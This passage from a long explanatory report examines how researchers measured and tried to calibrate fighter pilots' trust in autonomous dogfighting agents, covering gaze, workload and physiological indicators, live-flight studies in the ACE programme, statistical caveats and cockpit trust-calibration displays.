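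Ayoub and colleagues then tried to predict trust from moment to moment. They put 74 students in a desktop driving simulator and had usable data from 59. The simulated car drove itself but sometimes asked the driver to take over, for example because of a deer or a cyclist. Meanwhile, the students played Tetris on a tablet, with pieces that moved only when dragged. Unlike an ACE pilot doing battle management, a driver could therefore look away from the task without losing anything.

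The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. One group received eight correct takeover requests. For a second group, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and for a third, the car missed four of the hazards. Average trust was 8.0 in the group whose requests were all correct. Missed hazards lowered it to 5.6. False alarms barely lowered it, to 7.7, and Ayoub and colleagues left the false-alarm group out of their prediction model.

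The model used 17 measurements of the eyes, heart and skin from the 25 seconds before each rating to predict whether the pilot would give a rating of at least 5, which counted as trust, or lower, which counted as distrust. It was right 81.6 percent of the time, but this figure makes the signals look much more informative than they were. Because 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings counted as trust, always predicting trust would have been right 78.3 percent of the time. The signals did carry some information about trust, since the model scored 74.8 percent on a fairer test with equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, where guessing would score 50 percent.

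Even 74.8 percent may overstate how well the model would do on a new driver. Each student supplied dozens of ratings, and Ayoub and colleagues don't say whether they kept each student's ratings together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the model could have done well partly by identifying individual students who usually gave high or low ratings.

The directions of the effects matter more for ACE than the accuracy. As in the earlier studies, students looked at the road more when they trusted the car less. Skin conductance was higher when trust was higher, the opposite of what Walker's team had found. Ayoub and colleagues suggest this was because students who trusted the car got more excited about Tetris. Heart rate also tended to be higher with more trust, and heart rate variability lower, which usually indicates more mental effort.

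That is a problem for the idea that lower workload means more trust. A pilot who trusts the autonomy may put the spare attention into battle management and work just as hard as one who doesn't. Heart and skin signals indicate how aroused or busy a person is, but not what the person is busy with. Gaze gives some idea of that, and its relationship to trust was in the same direction in all three driving studies. The driving research therefore supports the cross-check ratio as a measure of trust better than it supports workload.

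More recent work still combines several signals. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues built a model that infers and predicts trust from body signals and measures embedded in a person's work. Its intended uses include crewed space missions and military teams. In their 2026 flight experiment, Smith and Schnell measured gaze, head position, workload and task performance, and measured trust separately rather than inferring it from these.

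## What did the instrumented flights find?

Highland and colleagues concluded that they could measure signs of trust in real time while a pilot sat through a live dogfight. Disengagements, the cross-check ratio and workload all worked as potential indicators of trust, and conventional subjective measures supported them. But the researchers hadn't yet determined whether the trust they measured was justified.

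Earlier studies looked at simulated ground combat and at automation in civil aviation, and mostly relied on people's own ratings, which researchers analyzed afterwards. Highland and colleagues describe their study as the first to measure objective indicators of trust in real time during realistic live flight.

### Nine pilots and nine vignettes

The Test Pilot School funded the research and supplied the nine evaluation pilots. The study was closely tied to ACE, although the acknowledgments thank the school and not DARPA. Highland and colleagues cite the program's 2019 briefing for prospective contractors, and two of them, Highland and Schnell, briefed DARPA on the project.

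The abstract describes the nine vignettes only as "operationally relevant" and does not list how they differed. They may have varied in difficulty, as in a closely related study, *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2024). Six Test Pilot School students in that study took part in dogfights in which an agent directed a human pilot, as in the L-29 flights, against an adversary set to low, medium or high difficulty. Three difficulty levels and three starting positions would make nine vignettes, but this is only a guess.

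The two groups of pilots may also overlap, so the studies may have included fewer than 15 different pilots in total. Both groups came from the same school, Highland and Schnell worked on both studies, and the papers appeared online eight days apart in October 2022.

### How well did the signals agree with the pilots' own ratings?

The most important finding is that the objective signals agreed with the subjective measures. Without that agreement, the researchers would have shown only that they could record eye movements and heartbeats in a jet. The abstract contains no figures for disengagements, cross-check ratios, workload or questionnaire scores. It also doesn't include how strong the agreement was or whether one signal did better than the others.

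Highland and colleagues recorded the battle-management score along with gaze and workload, but they don't list it among the potential indicators of trust. Perhaps the score didn't follow the pilots' ratings, or perhaps the researchers used it only to check that pilots were doing the task.

The researchers appear to have used the Kruskal–Wallis test, the chi-square test of independence and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, because the paper's references include guides to the first two and a comparison of the third with the t test. The Kruskal–Wallis and Wilcoxon tests use the order of the measurements instead of their exact sizes, which suits small samples, where one extreme value could distort an average. The chi-square test compares counts, such as how many fights with and without a disengagement received a low trust rating.

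In an invented example of the Kruskal–Wallis test, nine pilots each fly one fight. The researchers group the fights by the trust the pilots reported and rank all nine cross-check ratios from lowest (1) to highest (9).

| Reported trust | Cross-check ratios | Ranks | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 9, 8, 6 | 23 |
| Medium | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 7, 5, 4 | 16 |
| High | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 |

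If the ratio had nothing to do with trust, the three sums would tend to be similar. The test measures how far apart they are:

$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)} \sum_i \frac{R_i^2}{n_i} - 3(N+1)$$

Here $N$ is the number of fights, $R_i$ is the sum of ranks in group $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of fights in that group. $H$ is about 6.5. Chance would produce a value this high only about 1 percent of the time, so the researchers could reasonably conclude that pilots who reported less trust looked outside more.

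The test assumes that the measurements are independent, which is true of nine fights with nine pilots but not of 81 fights with the same nine. A pilot who looks outside a lot in one fight will probably do so in the next. If $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between pilots, then for estimating an average, 81 fights are worth only about

$$\frac{81}{1 + 8\rho}$$

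independent ones. With $\rho$ at 0.5, that is about 16. Repeated fights do have an advantage, because researchers can compare each pilot with himself or herself and so remove the lasting differences. But they need a test designed for such comparisons, and the Kruskal–Wallis test isn't one.

Nine pilots are also too few to show how strong a relationship is. If the researchers averaged each pilot's fights and found a correlation with a magnitude of 0.7 between the cross-check ratio and reported trust, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.07, almost no relationship, to 0.93, a nearly perfect one.

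### Agreement across pilots and within a fight

Even a strong correlation between the ratio and the ratings could reflect differences between pilots rather than changes in each pilot's trust. If cautious pilots reported low trust and looked outside a lot in every fight, while confident pilots reported high trust and rarely looked, the two measures would agree very well across the group. They would do so even if neither changed when the agent started flying badly. The ratio would then distinguish cautious pilots from confident ones, but it couldn't detect that a particular pilot had just lost trust in the agent.

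Highland and colleagues knew that people differ in this way, and cite research on the personalities of Air Force pilots and on the "perfect automation schema", a person's general expectation that automation will work flawlessly. The most informative result would be a correlation within each pilot, showing whether the pilot looked outside more than usual in the fights where they trusted the agent less than usual.

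Highland and colleagues showed that they could compute the indicators in real time, but support from questionnaires is much better evidence that the indicators follow trust from fight to fight than from second to second. A sensor can provide a new reading every second, while a questionnaire after a one-minute fight provides a single rating for the whole minute. Suppose a pilot trusted the agent for 50 seconds, was alarmed for five, and then relaxed. The rating might reflect the average or mostly the alarm, and in either case it can't confirm that the cross-check ratio jumped at the moment trust fell.

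Smith and Schnell later found that pilots' workload was lower and their trust higher when they had a new system for directing their attention. This would be expected if workload falls as trust rises, but the system may have changed each separately.

### Was the trust justified?

Highland and colleagues write that they still needed to sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. This is a large gap, because a pilot who trusts a bad agent is in more danger than one who doesn't.

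Suppose a pilot has a cross-check ratio of 0.2 in two fights, looking outside for one second for every five spent on the battle-management task. Flying by hand, the pilot would win either fight half the time. In the first fight, the agent has an 80 percent chance of winning, so the pilot is right not to take over. In the second, the agent's chance is 30 percent, and the same behavior is probably overtrust. The sensors would record the same thing in both fights, so the researchers also need to know the agent's chance of winning to tell them apart.

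Researchers can't determine an agent's chance of winning from the result of one fight, because an agent with a 30 percent chance still wins almost one time in three. Ideally, they would run the same agent from the same position many times in simulation and count its wins, although the simulation would have to resemble real flight closely enough. SoarTech planned something similar, which Taylor describes as an independent assessment of the autonomy based on its past performance in similar situations.

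The pilot's own chance of winning also changes during a fight. A pilot who has just spent 20 seconds assigning targets may not know where the opponent is, and would probably do worse after taking over than one who had been watching. The first pilot could therefore be right to leave a mediocre agent in control when the second should take over.

### Did pilots think the agent flew sensibly?

Lyons and colleagues developed a scale on which pilots rated how appropriate the agent's behavior was during each dogfight. This measure falls between the agent's performance and the pilot's trust. The ratings varied with how difficult the opponent was.

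The abstract doesn't report whether ratings rose or fell as the opponent got better. They plausibly fell, because a strong opponent forces the agent into awkward positions and punishes its mistakes, but the agent might also have looked bad against a weak opponent if it passed up easy chances to win. Either way, pilots' opinions of the agent varied between fights. Such variation is necessary but not sufficient for what Lee and See call resolution, in which trust rises and falls with the automation's capability. The ratings might have changed more than the agent's performance did, or in the wrong fights.

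These ratings could help explain the sensor data. Suppose pilots look outside more when the opponent is harder to beat. If they also rate the agent's behavior as less appropriate, they may be checking on it because they think it is flying badly. If their ratings stay the same, the fight itself probably drew their attention. But a study with only six pilots could miss a moderate change in the ratings.

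Appropriateness is also different from success. An agent might win by flying straight at its opponent and passing closer than training rules allow, which a test pilot would reasonably call inappropriate. An agent can also choose every maneuver correctly and still lose to an opponent that started with a large advantage. The scale therefore measures a pilot's expert opinion of the agent's behavior. That opinion is useful when the agent's true abilities are unknown, but it can't replace an independent measurement of them.

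### Which parts of a fight were hard work?

In a master's thesis that Schnell supervised, Thompson looked for the phases of air combat in which a pilot's workload rises or falls, hoping to use them to understand trust.

He starts from the premise that a human pilot can take on other jobs while the autonomy flies only if workload is at a suitable level. Highland and colleagues' study used workload slightly differently, as a possible sign of trust. A pilot can trust the autonomy completely and still have no capacity for a second or third task because the battle-management task is too demanding.

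Thompson separates causes of workload in the fight, such as the distance between aircraft and their relative positions, from those in the cockpit, such as the number of tasks. He doesn't report in the public abstract which of these raised workload or by how much, so the thesis is more useful here for its approach than its results.

Each factor is likely to matter. Two jets flying toward each other at 300 miles per hour each will close a one-mile gap in six seconds, so a pilot has little time to judge whether they will pass safely. An opponent behind the aircraft is more dangerous and harder to see, since the pilot has to twist around to look. A second request for a decision may arrive before the pilot has dealt with the first.

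If researchers knew the usual effect of each factor, they could subtract it. They would treat workload as a sum:

$$\text{workload} = \text{pilot's usual level} + \text{effect of the fight} + \text{effect of the cockpit} + \text{remainder}$$

In a hypothetical example, a pilot usually has a workload of 3 on a 10-point scale, a close pass typically adds 2, and a busy moment on the battle-management task adds 1. When both happen at once, the expected workload is 6. If the reading is 8, distrust is one possible explanation for the extra 2 points. Without adjusting for the pass and the task, an analyst might attribute the whole 5-point increase to distrust.

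The adjustment can also remove too much. The autonomy partly determines where the two aircraft are, and a bad agent may repeatedly let the opponent get behind it. Pilots would have good reason to distrust such an agent, and their workload would rise whenever the opponent got behind. But subtracting the usual effect of having an opponent behind would also subtract most of the effect of the agent's bad flying. It would be better to compare agents from the same starting position and not adjust for the positions that follow.

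Thompson also hoped to learn which agent behaviors and cockpit displays would help pilots do their other tasks. Those findings could lead to a simple improvement even if workload turns out to be a poor measure of trust. For example, if close passes leave pilots no spare attention, the battle-management system could delay non-urgent requests until the aircraft have separated.

### Asking pilots what they were thinking

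Another way to interpret a glance or a jump in workload is to ask the pilot. In the think-aloud method, people describe their thoughts while they work, but a pilot in a dogfight may be too overloaded to talk. A questionnaire afterwards is easier, but it depends on the pilot's self-awareness and gives too few data points for a fight that changes from second to second.

As a compromise, researchers studying trust in air-to-air combat filmed people during flight. They later played the recordings back, pausing at events they had chosen in advance to ask what the person had been thinking at the time. Study staff then sorted the comments and the behavior visible in the video into categories.

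The description of the method doesn't name ACE, but a link is plausible because the work concerned autonomy in air combat and one of its categories is "paddle", ACE's slang for a disengagement. It is also unclear whether "flight" meant a real jet or a virtual-reality cockpit like SoarTech's. The categories are good evidence of what researchers thought they needed to distinguish when pilots supervise such autonomy, but given these uncertainties, they shouldn't count as a result of the L-29 flights.

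The video method adapts the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which tests how well people understand what is happening around them. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) explains that the experimenter freezes a flight simulator at random moments, blanks the displays and asks the pilot about the situation. The experimenter then scores the answers against the actual state of the simulation. A real flight can't be paused, and the review notes that freezes remain hard to fit into real-world exercises. Stopping a recording avoids this problem and the disruption of interrupting a simulation.

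Switching from the simulator to video makes pilots' answers harder to check. With SAGAT, researchers can compare a pilot's answer about where the opponent is with the opponent's actual position, but they can't check an account of a past thought this way. By the time of the replay, the pilot also knows how the fight ended, so "I was starting to worry" may be a memory or a reconstruction. The video can bring back details that the pilot would otherwise forget, but it can also help the pilot invent a reason for a glance that had none.

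Choosing the events in advance also affects the results. If researchers stop mostly at close passes and sudden turns, they will hear a lot about surprise and danger but little about the quiet stretches in which a pilot has stopped checking the autonomy, where one would expect overtrust. Adding some random stops, as in SAGAT, would help.

### The categories in the codebook

The codebook has 13 categories. To write it, the researchers drew on Schaefer's 2016 scale for measuring people's trust in robots and on factors from Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of trust in automation. The explanations below are inferred from the category names.

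| Categories | What they appear to cover |
|---|---|
| Paddle; thinking about paddling | The pilot switched off the autonomy, or considered it |
| Forced reliance | The pilot left the autonomy on for lack of a better option |
| Trust level | How much trust the pilot expressed |
| Look at autonomy for reason other than lack of trust | The pilot checked on the autonomy out of curiosity, habit or interest in the fight |
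| Predictable; surprise; transparency | Whether the pilot could foresee and understand what the autonomy did |
| Distance threshold; situational risk perception | How close was too close, and how dangerous the moment seemed |
| Error type; meet needs of mission | What the autonomy got wrong, and whether it did what the mission required |
| Uncomfortable/feeling sick | Physical discomfort |

"Thinking about paddling" may be the most useful category for measuring trust, because the switch doesn't record the times a pilot considered taking over but didn't. If a pilot considered taking over four times and did it once, the replay would give researchers four moments of doubt to study instead of one. They could then check whether the cross-check ratio or workload had risen before each.

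"Forced reliance" covers cases like that of the pilot in the steep turn, where only the pilot's own account reveals the lack of trust. Similarly, the category for looking at the autonomy for other reasons covers glances that only the pilot's account can explain. Its inclusion suggests that the researchers expected some glances to have nothing to do with distrust. If they counted these glances, they could estimate how often the cross-check ratio is misleading.

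A nauseated pilot may sweat, stop working on the battle-management task and even switch off the autonomy without thinking that the autonomy is flying badly. Evaluation pilots are prone to nausea because they look down at a screen and, as passengers, can't anticipate each turn the way a pilot who is flying can.

### Would two coders agree?

Sorting comments into categories requires judgment. If a pilot says, "I didn't expect that, but it worked," one coder might choose "surprise" while another adds "meet needs of mission". The researchers therefore calculated inter-rater reliability, which measures how consistently different coders classify the same material. The abstract doesn't give the values.

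The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two coders agree, but this can look high by chance when a category is rare. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. For example, two coders might decide whether "surprise" applies to each of 100 stops. Both choose it for 10 stops, neither chooses it for 80, and each chooses it alone for 5. They agree 90 percent of the time, but because each used the category for 15 percent of the stops, they would have agreed 74.5 percent of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore only about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

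An average over all 13 categories could hide large differences between them. Coders should almost always agree about "paddle", because they can see or hear the pilot take over. "Forced reliance" requires them to decide why the pilot did nothing, and "trust level" requires them to judge how strongly a casual remark expresses an attitude. These two categories would add the most to the sensor data, but they are probably also the hardest to code consistently.

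## Could cockpit displays bring trust to the right level?

SoarTech wanted the cockpit to respond to a pilot's trust during the fight, while there was still time to correct it. The display would show information meant to lower trust that was too high and raise trust that was too low.

### Why calibration needs three things at once

According to Taylor, such a system must continuously measure both the pilot's trust and the autonomy's trustworthiness, and use the comparison to change what the pilot sees. A system that measured only trust could detect that a pilot had stopped checking on the agent, but not whether that was a mistake. A system that measured only trustworthiness could show the agent's chances of success to every pilot, including those who had already judged them correctly and those too busy to read them. With both measurements but no way to change the display, researchers could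 find a mismatch after landing, which would help with training but not during the fight.

The two measurements also have to describe the same moment. If software estimates trust from the last 10 seconds of gaze, and the opponent gained the advantage two seconds ago, most of the estimate reflects how the pilot felt while the agent was doing well. Comparing that estimate with the agent's new, lower chances would make the pilot look overtrusting before the pilot had time to react.

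SoarTech didn't have the complete system in the program's first phase. By November 2021, it had modeled pilots' trust and tested a display that showed the AI's trustworthiness. According to Halldale, the next step was to compare pilots' trust with the AI's trustworthiness and then calibrate the pilots' trust.

Taylor also mentions changing the autonomy's behavior instead of the display. For example, an agent could fly gentler turns whenever its pilot seemed uneasy. That might calm the pilot, but gentler turns can let an opponent get behind the aircraft, so it is safer to start by changing the display.

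### A test for overtrust and undertrust

SoarTech's rule for deciding which way trust should move, with its three probabilities $P_{auto}$ (the agent's), $P_{man}$ (the pilot's) and $P_{trust}$ (the pilot's estimate of the agent's), comes from Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. Their full version has a fourth, $\hat{P}_{man}$, which is the person's estimate of his or her own chance by hand:

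$$\text{overtrust: } P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man} \text{ and } P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

$$\text{undertrust: } P_{trust} < \hat{P}_{man} \text{ and } P_{man} < P_{auto}$$

Each line gives the comparison as the pilot sees it, followed by the true comparison. The pilot makes an error when the two disagree. Taylor's slides leave out $\hat{P}_{man}$, which amounts to assuming that pilots know their own ability.

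Three hypothetical pilots, all of whom judge their own ability correctly, show how the test works.

| | Agent's real chance of winning | Pilot's chance by hand | Pilot's estimate of the agent | Pilot's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 45% | 60% | 75% | Leaves the agent in control | Overtrust |
| Pilot B | 70% | 55% | 40% | Takes over | Undertrust |
| Pilot C | 70% | 55% | 95% | Leaves the agent in control | Right choice, wrong estimate |

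Pilot C overestimates the agent's chance of winning by 25 points, almost as much as Pilot A does. This isn't an error under the test, but it could become one in the next fight. If the agent starts from a worse position, where it wins only 45 percent of the time, and Pilot C still expects it to win 95 percent of the time, that belief is overtrust. A display triggered only by wrong choices would give Pilot C no warning until then.

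The simplified test also misses pilots who misjudge their own ability. For example, a pilot might correctly believe that the agent wins 65 percent of the time, but expect to win 75 percent by hand when the true figure is 55. This pilot would take over when they shouldn't. Okamura and Yamada's full test classifies the error as undertrust, while the version on Taylor's slides finds no error, because 65 is higher than 55. "Undertrust" is a misleading name, though, because the pilot is right about the agent. A display designed to raise trust in the agent would target the wrong belief.

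The test is attractive partly because nobody has to measure $P_{trust}$ or $\hat{P}_{man}$. If a person leaves the automation on, Okamura and Yamada infer that the person rates its ability above their own. They suggest that an on/off switch could supply this information continuously, as the paddle switch in a fighter does. An ACE system could therefore apply this test without heart and gaze signals, although those signals would reveal growing doubt before the pilot acts on it.

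The test can also allow for a second job. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the person's ability by a coefficient, $\gamma$, which is below 1 when the person has a reason not to do the task by hand:

$$P'_{man} = \gamma \times P_{man}$$

If a pilot would win 70 percent of dogfights by hand and the agent would win 60 percent, the pilot should take over when only winning the dogfight matters. But if taking over also means abandoning the battle-management task, a $\gamma$ of 0.8 lowers the pilot's 70 percent to 56 percent, and the agent should stay in control. Okamura and Yamada suggest finding $\gamma$ with experiments in which people do two tasks at once, which ACE's dual operational task could provide. Someone would still have to decide how bad neglecting the battle is compared with losing the dogfight.

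### What happened when people were warned

Okamura and Yamada tested their method on 116 people who inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at the image themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50 percent, while participants who looked at the images themselves were still right more than 80 percent of the time.

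An indicator on the screen showed the drone's current reliability throughout, but it made little difference. Participants who had only the indicator inspected by hand 15 percent of the time before the storm and 22 percent during it, a change that was not statistically significant.

The other participants also received a cue when they chose the automatic inspection during the storm and had done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a written message that the choice "might not be a good idea." In the group with the written message, manual inspections rose from 17 to 63 percent. The other cues raised them to between 37 and 42 percent.

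Taylor's slides overstate the result in saying that any kind of cue improved calibration compared with none. All four groups inspected by hand more often once the storm began, but only the group with the written message did so significantly more than the group without cues. That group also distinguished potholes from clear road significantly better than the group without cues, although the percentage of correct inspections didn't differ significantly between groups.

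The participants who ignored the indicator may have trusted the drone less than their behavior suggests. They had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints, and the designers estimated that inspecting them all by hand would take 550. They had time for about 14 manual inspections, which was enough for most of the storm, but the time limit still gave them a reason to let the drone help. Okamura and Yamada reply that people who received cues switched to manual inspection despite the extra time.

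The experiment is encouraging for SoarTech because it suggests that a well-timed warning can work where a constant display fails. But Okamura and Yamada tested only overtrust, and they knew the drone's reliability because they had set it themselves. In a dogfight, the software would have to estimate the agent's reliability from moment to moment.

### SoarTech's virtual-reality cockpit

SoarTech tried its ideas in TrustMATE, its virtual-reality cockpit, whose headset had built-in eye tracking. The company's designers first interviewed pilots, who wanted to know about safety, performance and the state of the fight, and how each was changing. The designers then added a cue for each.

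The situation indicator showed whether the aircraft was offensive (at an advantage over the opponent), neutral or defensive (at a disadvantage), and which way the fight was moving. The autonomy supplied this assessment, so pilots could compare it with their own. If the autonomy reported "offensive" with an opponent close behind, the pilot would have good reason to doubt it.

The win estimate "W30: 75" meant a 75 percent chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. SoarTech intended an independent assessor to calculate this, rather than the autonomy, so that an overconfident agent couldn't give itself a high score.

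The maneuver warning showed the direction and strength of a turn seconds before it happened, and played a sound if the predicted G-forces passed a threshold. This would help a pilot who was looking down at the battle-management task and would otherwise notice a hard turn only when pressed into the seat. It might also keep the pilot from mistaking a planned turn for a malfunction.

Pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was defensive. This agrees with Okamura and Yamada's idea of showing a cue only when trust needs correcting. Hiding the indicator the rest of the time would also leave more room for flight information on a crowded display. But a pilot who sees it only when the aircraft is defensive won't see it show the agent doing well, and may come to trust the agent too little.

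The maneuver warning wasn't fully working when pilots evaluated it. SoarTech expected it to be more useful in real flight, since a person in a headset on the ground feels no G-forces to brace for.

These were early reactions to a prototype. The findings Taylor presented in 2022 covered which cues pilots liked and which worked technically. A pilot can like a cue that makes calibration worse, so the prototype still needed a test of whether pilots made better choices with it than without it. SoarTech's product description, *TrustMATE*, now advertises a complete solution for calibrating trust and lists dogfighting among its proven uses.

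### Why the win estimate was hard to compute

Taylor reported that the win estimate was hard to compute and would be useful only if reliable. He thought it would probably have to combine the autonomy's self-assessment with the independent one.

Checking such a number takes many fights. If the display shows 75 percent at one moment in each of 100 separate fights, and the agent goes on to win within 30 seconds in 75 of them, the margin of error is about 8.5 points either way. Those 100 fights would test only one value of the estimate. The L-29 experiment had at most 81 fights, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation. Javorsek warned in his slides that developers must anticipate mismatches between simulation and reality.

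The 30-second limit makes the number easy to misread. If two evenly matched jets circle each other for a minute, the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds might be only 10 percent even though it isn't losing. The same 10 percent could also mean that the opponent is about to shoot. The situation indicator would help pilots tell these cases apart, but a pilot who glanced only at the number could take over unnecessarily.

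Even if the display perfectly estimates the agent's chance of winning, it doesn't show the pilot's own chance of winning when flying manually, which the pilot needs for comparison.

SoarTech also depended on the autonomy's developers for its data, and Taylor noted that different agents didn't produce equivalent information. Javorsek's slides suggest this is because a rules-based agent is predictable and easy to explain, whereas an agent trained end to end by reinforcement learning (trial and error) offers very little explanation. Some learned agents may choose only their next control input, so they would have no planned turn for a maneuver warning to show.

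The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, too fast for a person to follow, so SoarTech had to slow the information down. This makes the display easier to read but delays bad news. If the win estimate drops suddenly from 80 to 30 percent and the display averages the last four seconds, it will still show 55 percent two seconds later. A pilot who would win half the time by hand, and who relied on the display, would then leave the agent in control even though its current estimate was only 30 percent.

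### Do confidence displays help?

SoarTech based the win estimate partly on an older experiment. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its confidence in its current advice. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

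As a side effect of this success, many of these pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). A fighter pilot might treat a low win estimate the same way and take over from an agent that was in a bad position but still the better choice.

Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from confidence information in their own experiment. They asked 131 students to choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with the help of a recommender that was right 75 percent of the time. Some students also saw whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students relied less on low-confidence advice, and so rejected more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice. Their decisions were no more accurate overall. Explaining how the recommender had reached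 its advice did make students' decisions more accurate, and also faster.

The students had time to read explanations, but a pilot in a dogfight often won't. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots are a closer comparison because they were handling an aircraft, but icing develops more slowly than a dogfight. The win estimate is therefore a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is mixed, and its value depends heavily on whether pilots can learn what a low number does and doesn't mean.

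The wording of a cue matters too. In another icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches with no aid, with a status display that described the problem, or with a command display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays.

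Okamura and Yamada's most effective cue came closest to telling people what to do, but a directive cue does more harm when it is wrong. SoarTech's three cues only described the situation. That was sensible while the win estimate was unreliable, but pilots may find such cues easier to ignore.

### Directing the pilot's attention

Smith and Schnell argue that pilots must divide their attention well between monitoring the autonomy for safety and their other tasks. Their experiment, published in January 2026, therefore tested a system meant to calibrate attention rather than trust, though it might affect trust too.

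Kyle Smith, of Edwards Air Force Base, and Schnell had participants do their combat-related tasks in flight with and without the attention-calibration system. With it, participants had more trust, a lower workload and better overall performance on the tasks. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, the number of participants or the type of aircraft, so it's unclear from the abstract how much a squadron would gain.

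The combination of results is promising. A display that just gave pilots more to read would probably have increased their workload, and one that made them watch the autonomy constantly would have hurt their task performance. The results are also more relevant to ACE than those of the drone or icing experiments because they come from real flight.

It is less clear what the pilots were trusting. An attention system could, for example, alert a pilot to look up when the two jets are about to pass close to each other. Between alerts, the pilot could concentrate on the battle, confident that the system would flag anything that needed checking. That pilot trusts the alerts at least as much as the agent. The extra trust may be justified while the alerts work, but it would be dangerous if they failed and the pilot no longer checked without them.

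### Does a rise in trust show better calibration?

Higher trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before. In a hypothetical study with one strong agent and one weak agent, the same average increase could bring pilots' trust closer to the right level or move it further away. The figures for each agent are the pilots' average estimates of its chance of winning.

| | Strong agent (really wins 80%) | Weak agent (really wins 40%) | Average estimate | Average error |
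|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 60% | 50% | 55% | 15 points |
| With the display, first possibility | 80% | 50% | 65% | 5 points |
| With the display, second possibility | 65% | 65% | 65% | 20 points |

In both cases, the display raises average trust by 10 points. In the first, pilots recognize that the strong agent is strong. In the second, they no longer distinguish between the agents, and a pilot who would win 55 percent of fights by hand now leaves the weak agent in control. A study that reported only average trust would count the two results as equally successful.

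Smith and Schnell's pilots also did better on their other tasks, but this doesn't show that their trust was at the right level. A pilot who unwisely stopped watching a weak agent would also have more time for the battle-management task and would probably score higher on it.

A better test would vary how good the agent is. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically check whether trust is appropriate by changing a system's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it. In ACE, each pilot could fly with a strong and a weak agent, with and without the display. A good display would increase the difference in reliance between the two agents. Researchers could also insert occasional bad maneuvers, with the safety pilot ready to stop them, and time how long the evaluation pilot took to notice.

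Scielzo and Lin (2025) used a similar design on the ground in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, flew an F-16 simulator and directed uncrewed aircraft against air defenses. A tablet showed how likely each contact was to be a real target, and in some missions the researchers made these scores misleading. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale on the same tablet, which blinked if they hadn't entered a rating for 45 seconds. The ratings were informative about trust, but a dogfight could end before the tablet first prompted a pilot for one.

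Such a study should measure both trust and reliance, because the two can differ. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colors. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other. The groups didn't differ in how much they trusted the aid, but how much they depended on it followed its reliability. Trust ratings alone would have missed this change in behavior.

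### Should the aim be to increase trust or calibrate it?

DARPA wanted ACE both to increase trust and to calibrate it. A display can increase trust without calibrating it, for example by making pilots trust every agent more.

A good argument for increasing trust first is that, as Okamura and Yamada explain, people often can't get the evidence that would change their opinion of automation until they change their behavior. A pilot who takes over at the first strange turn never finds out whether the turn would have worked. Encouraging that pilot to leave the agent on a little longer in a safe exercise would provide evidence that might correct the distrust.

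Javorsek's account of the car industry offers a way to do this. Carmakers introduced assistance features one at a time, which let them verify each feature while drivers grew used to it. A fighter pilot's trust is likely to be reasonably well calibrated if it grows the same way, from watching simple functions work.

Overtrust can sustain itself in the same way, though. A pilot who never looks up doesn't see the near misses that would give them reason to look up more. Increasing trust would make this worse. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues on similar grounds for calibrating trust, and against "unidirectional efforts to increase trust" in technology.

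In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that few US military research programs on AI or autonomy focused directly on trust between people and machines. Most tried to "build trust into the system" with features such as transparency and reliability. A more reliable system deserves more trust, but transparency can just make people more willing to accept a system's advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two of their group's earlier studies in which clearer explanations helped people tell good advice from bad but also biased them toward accepting advice in general.

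Calibrating a pilot's trust is difficult partly because warnings to trust the agent less will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a pilot would do better than the agent in 10 out of 100 moments. A detector that catches 90 percent of these moments and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the others would produce nine correct warnings and nine false ones. A pilot who took over at every warning would be wrong half the time and might soon start ignoring the warnings.

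A warning could prompt the pilot to look up rather than take over. Nine false alarms would then mean nine glances, taking perhaps 10 or 20 seconds in all from battle management. The pilot could judge the situation before deciding whether to paddle off. This is a good reason to calibrate attention, as Smith and Schnell did, even if the larger aim is to calibrate trust.

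## How did the tests move from simulation to full-size jets?

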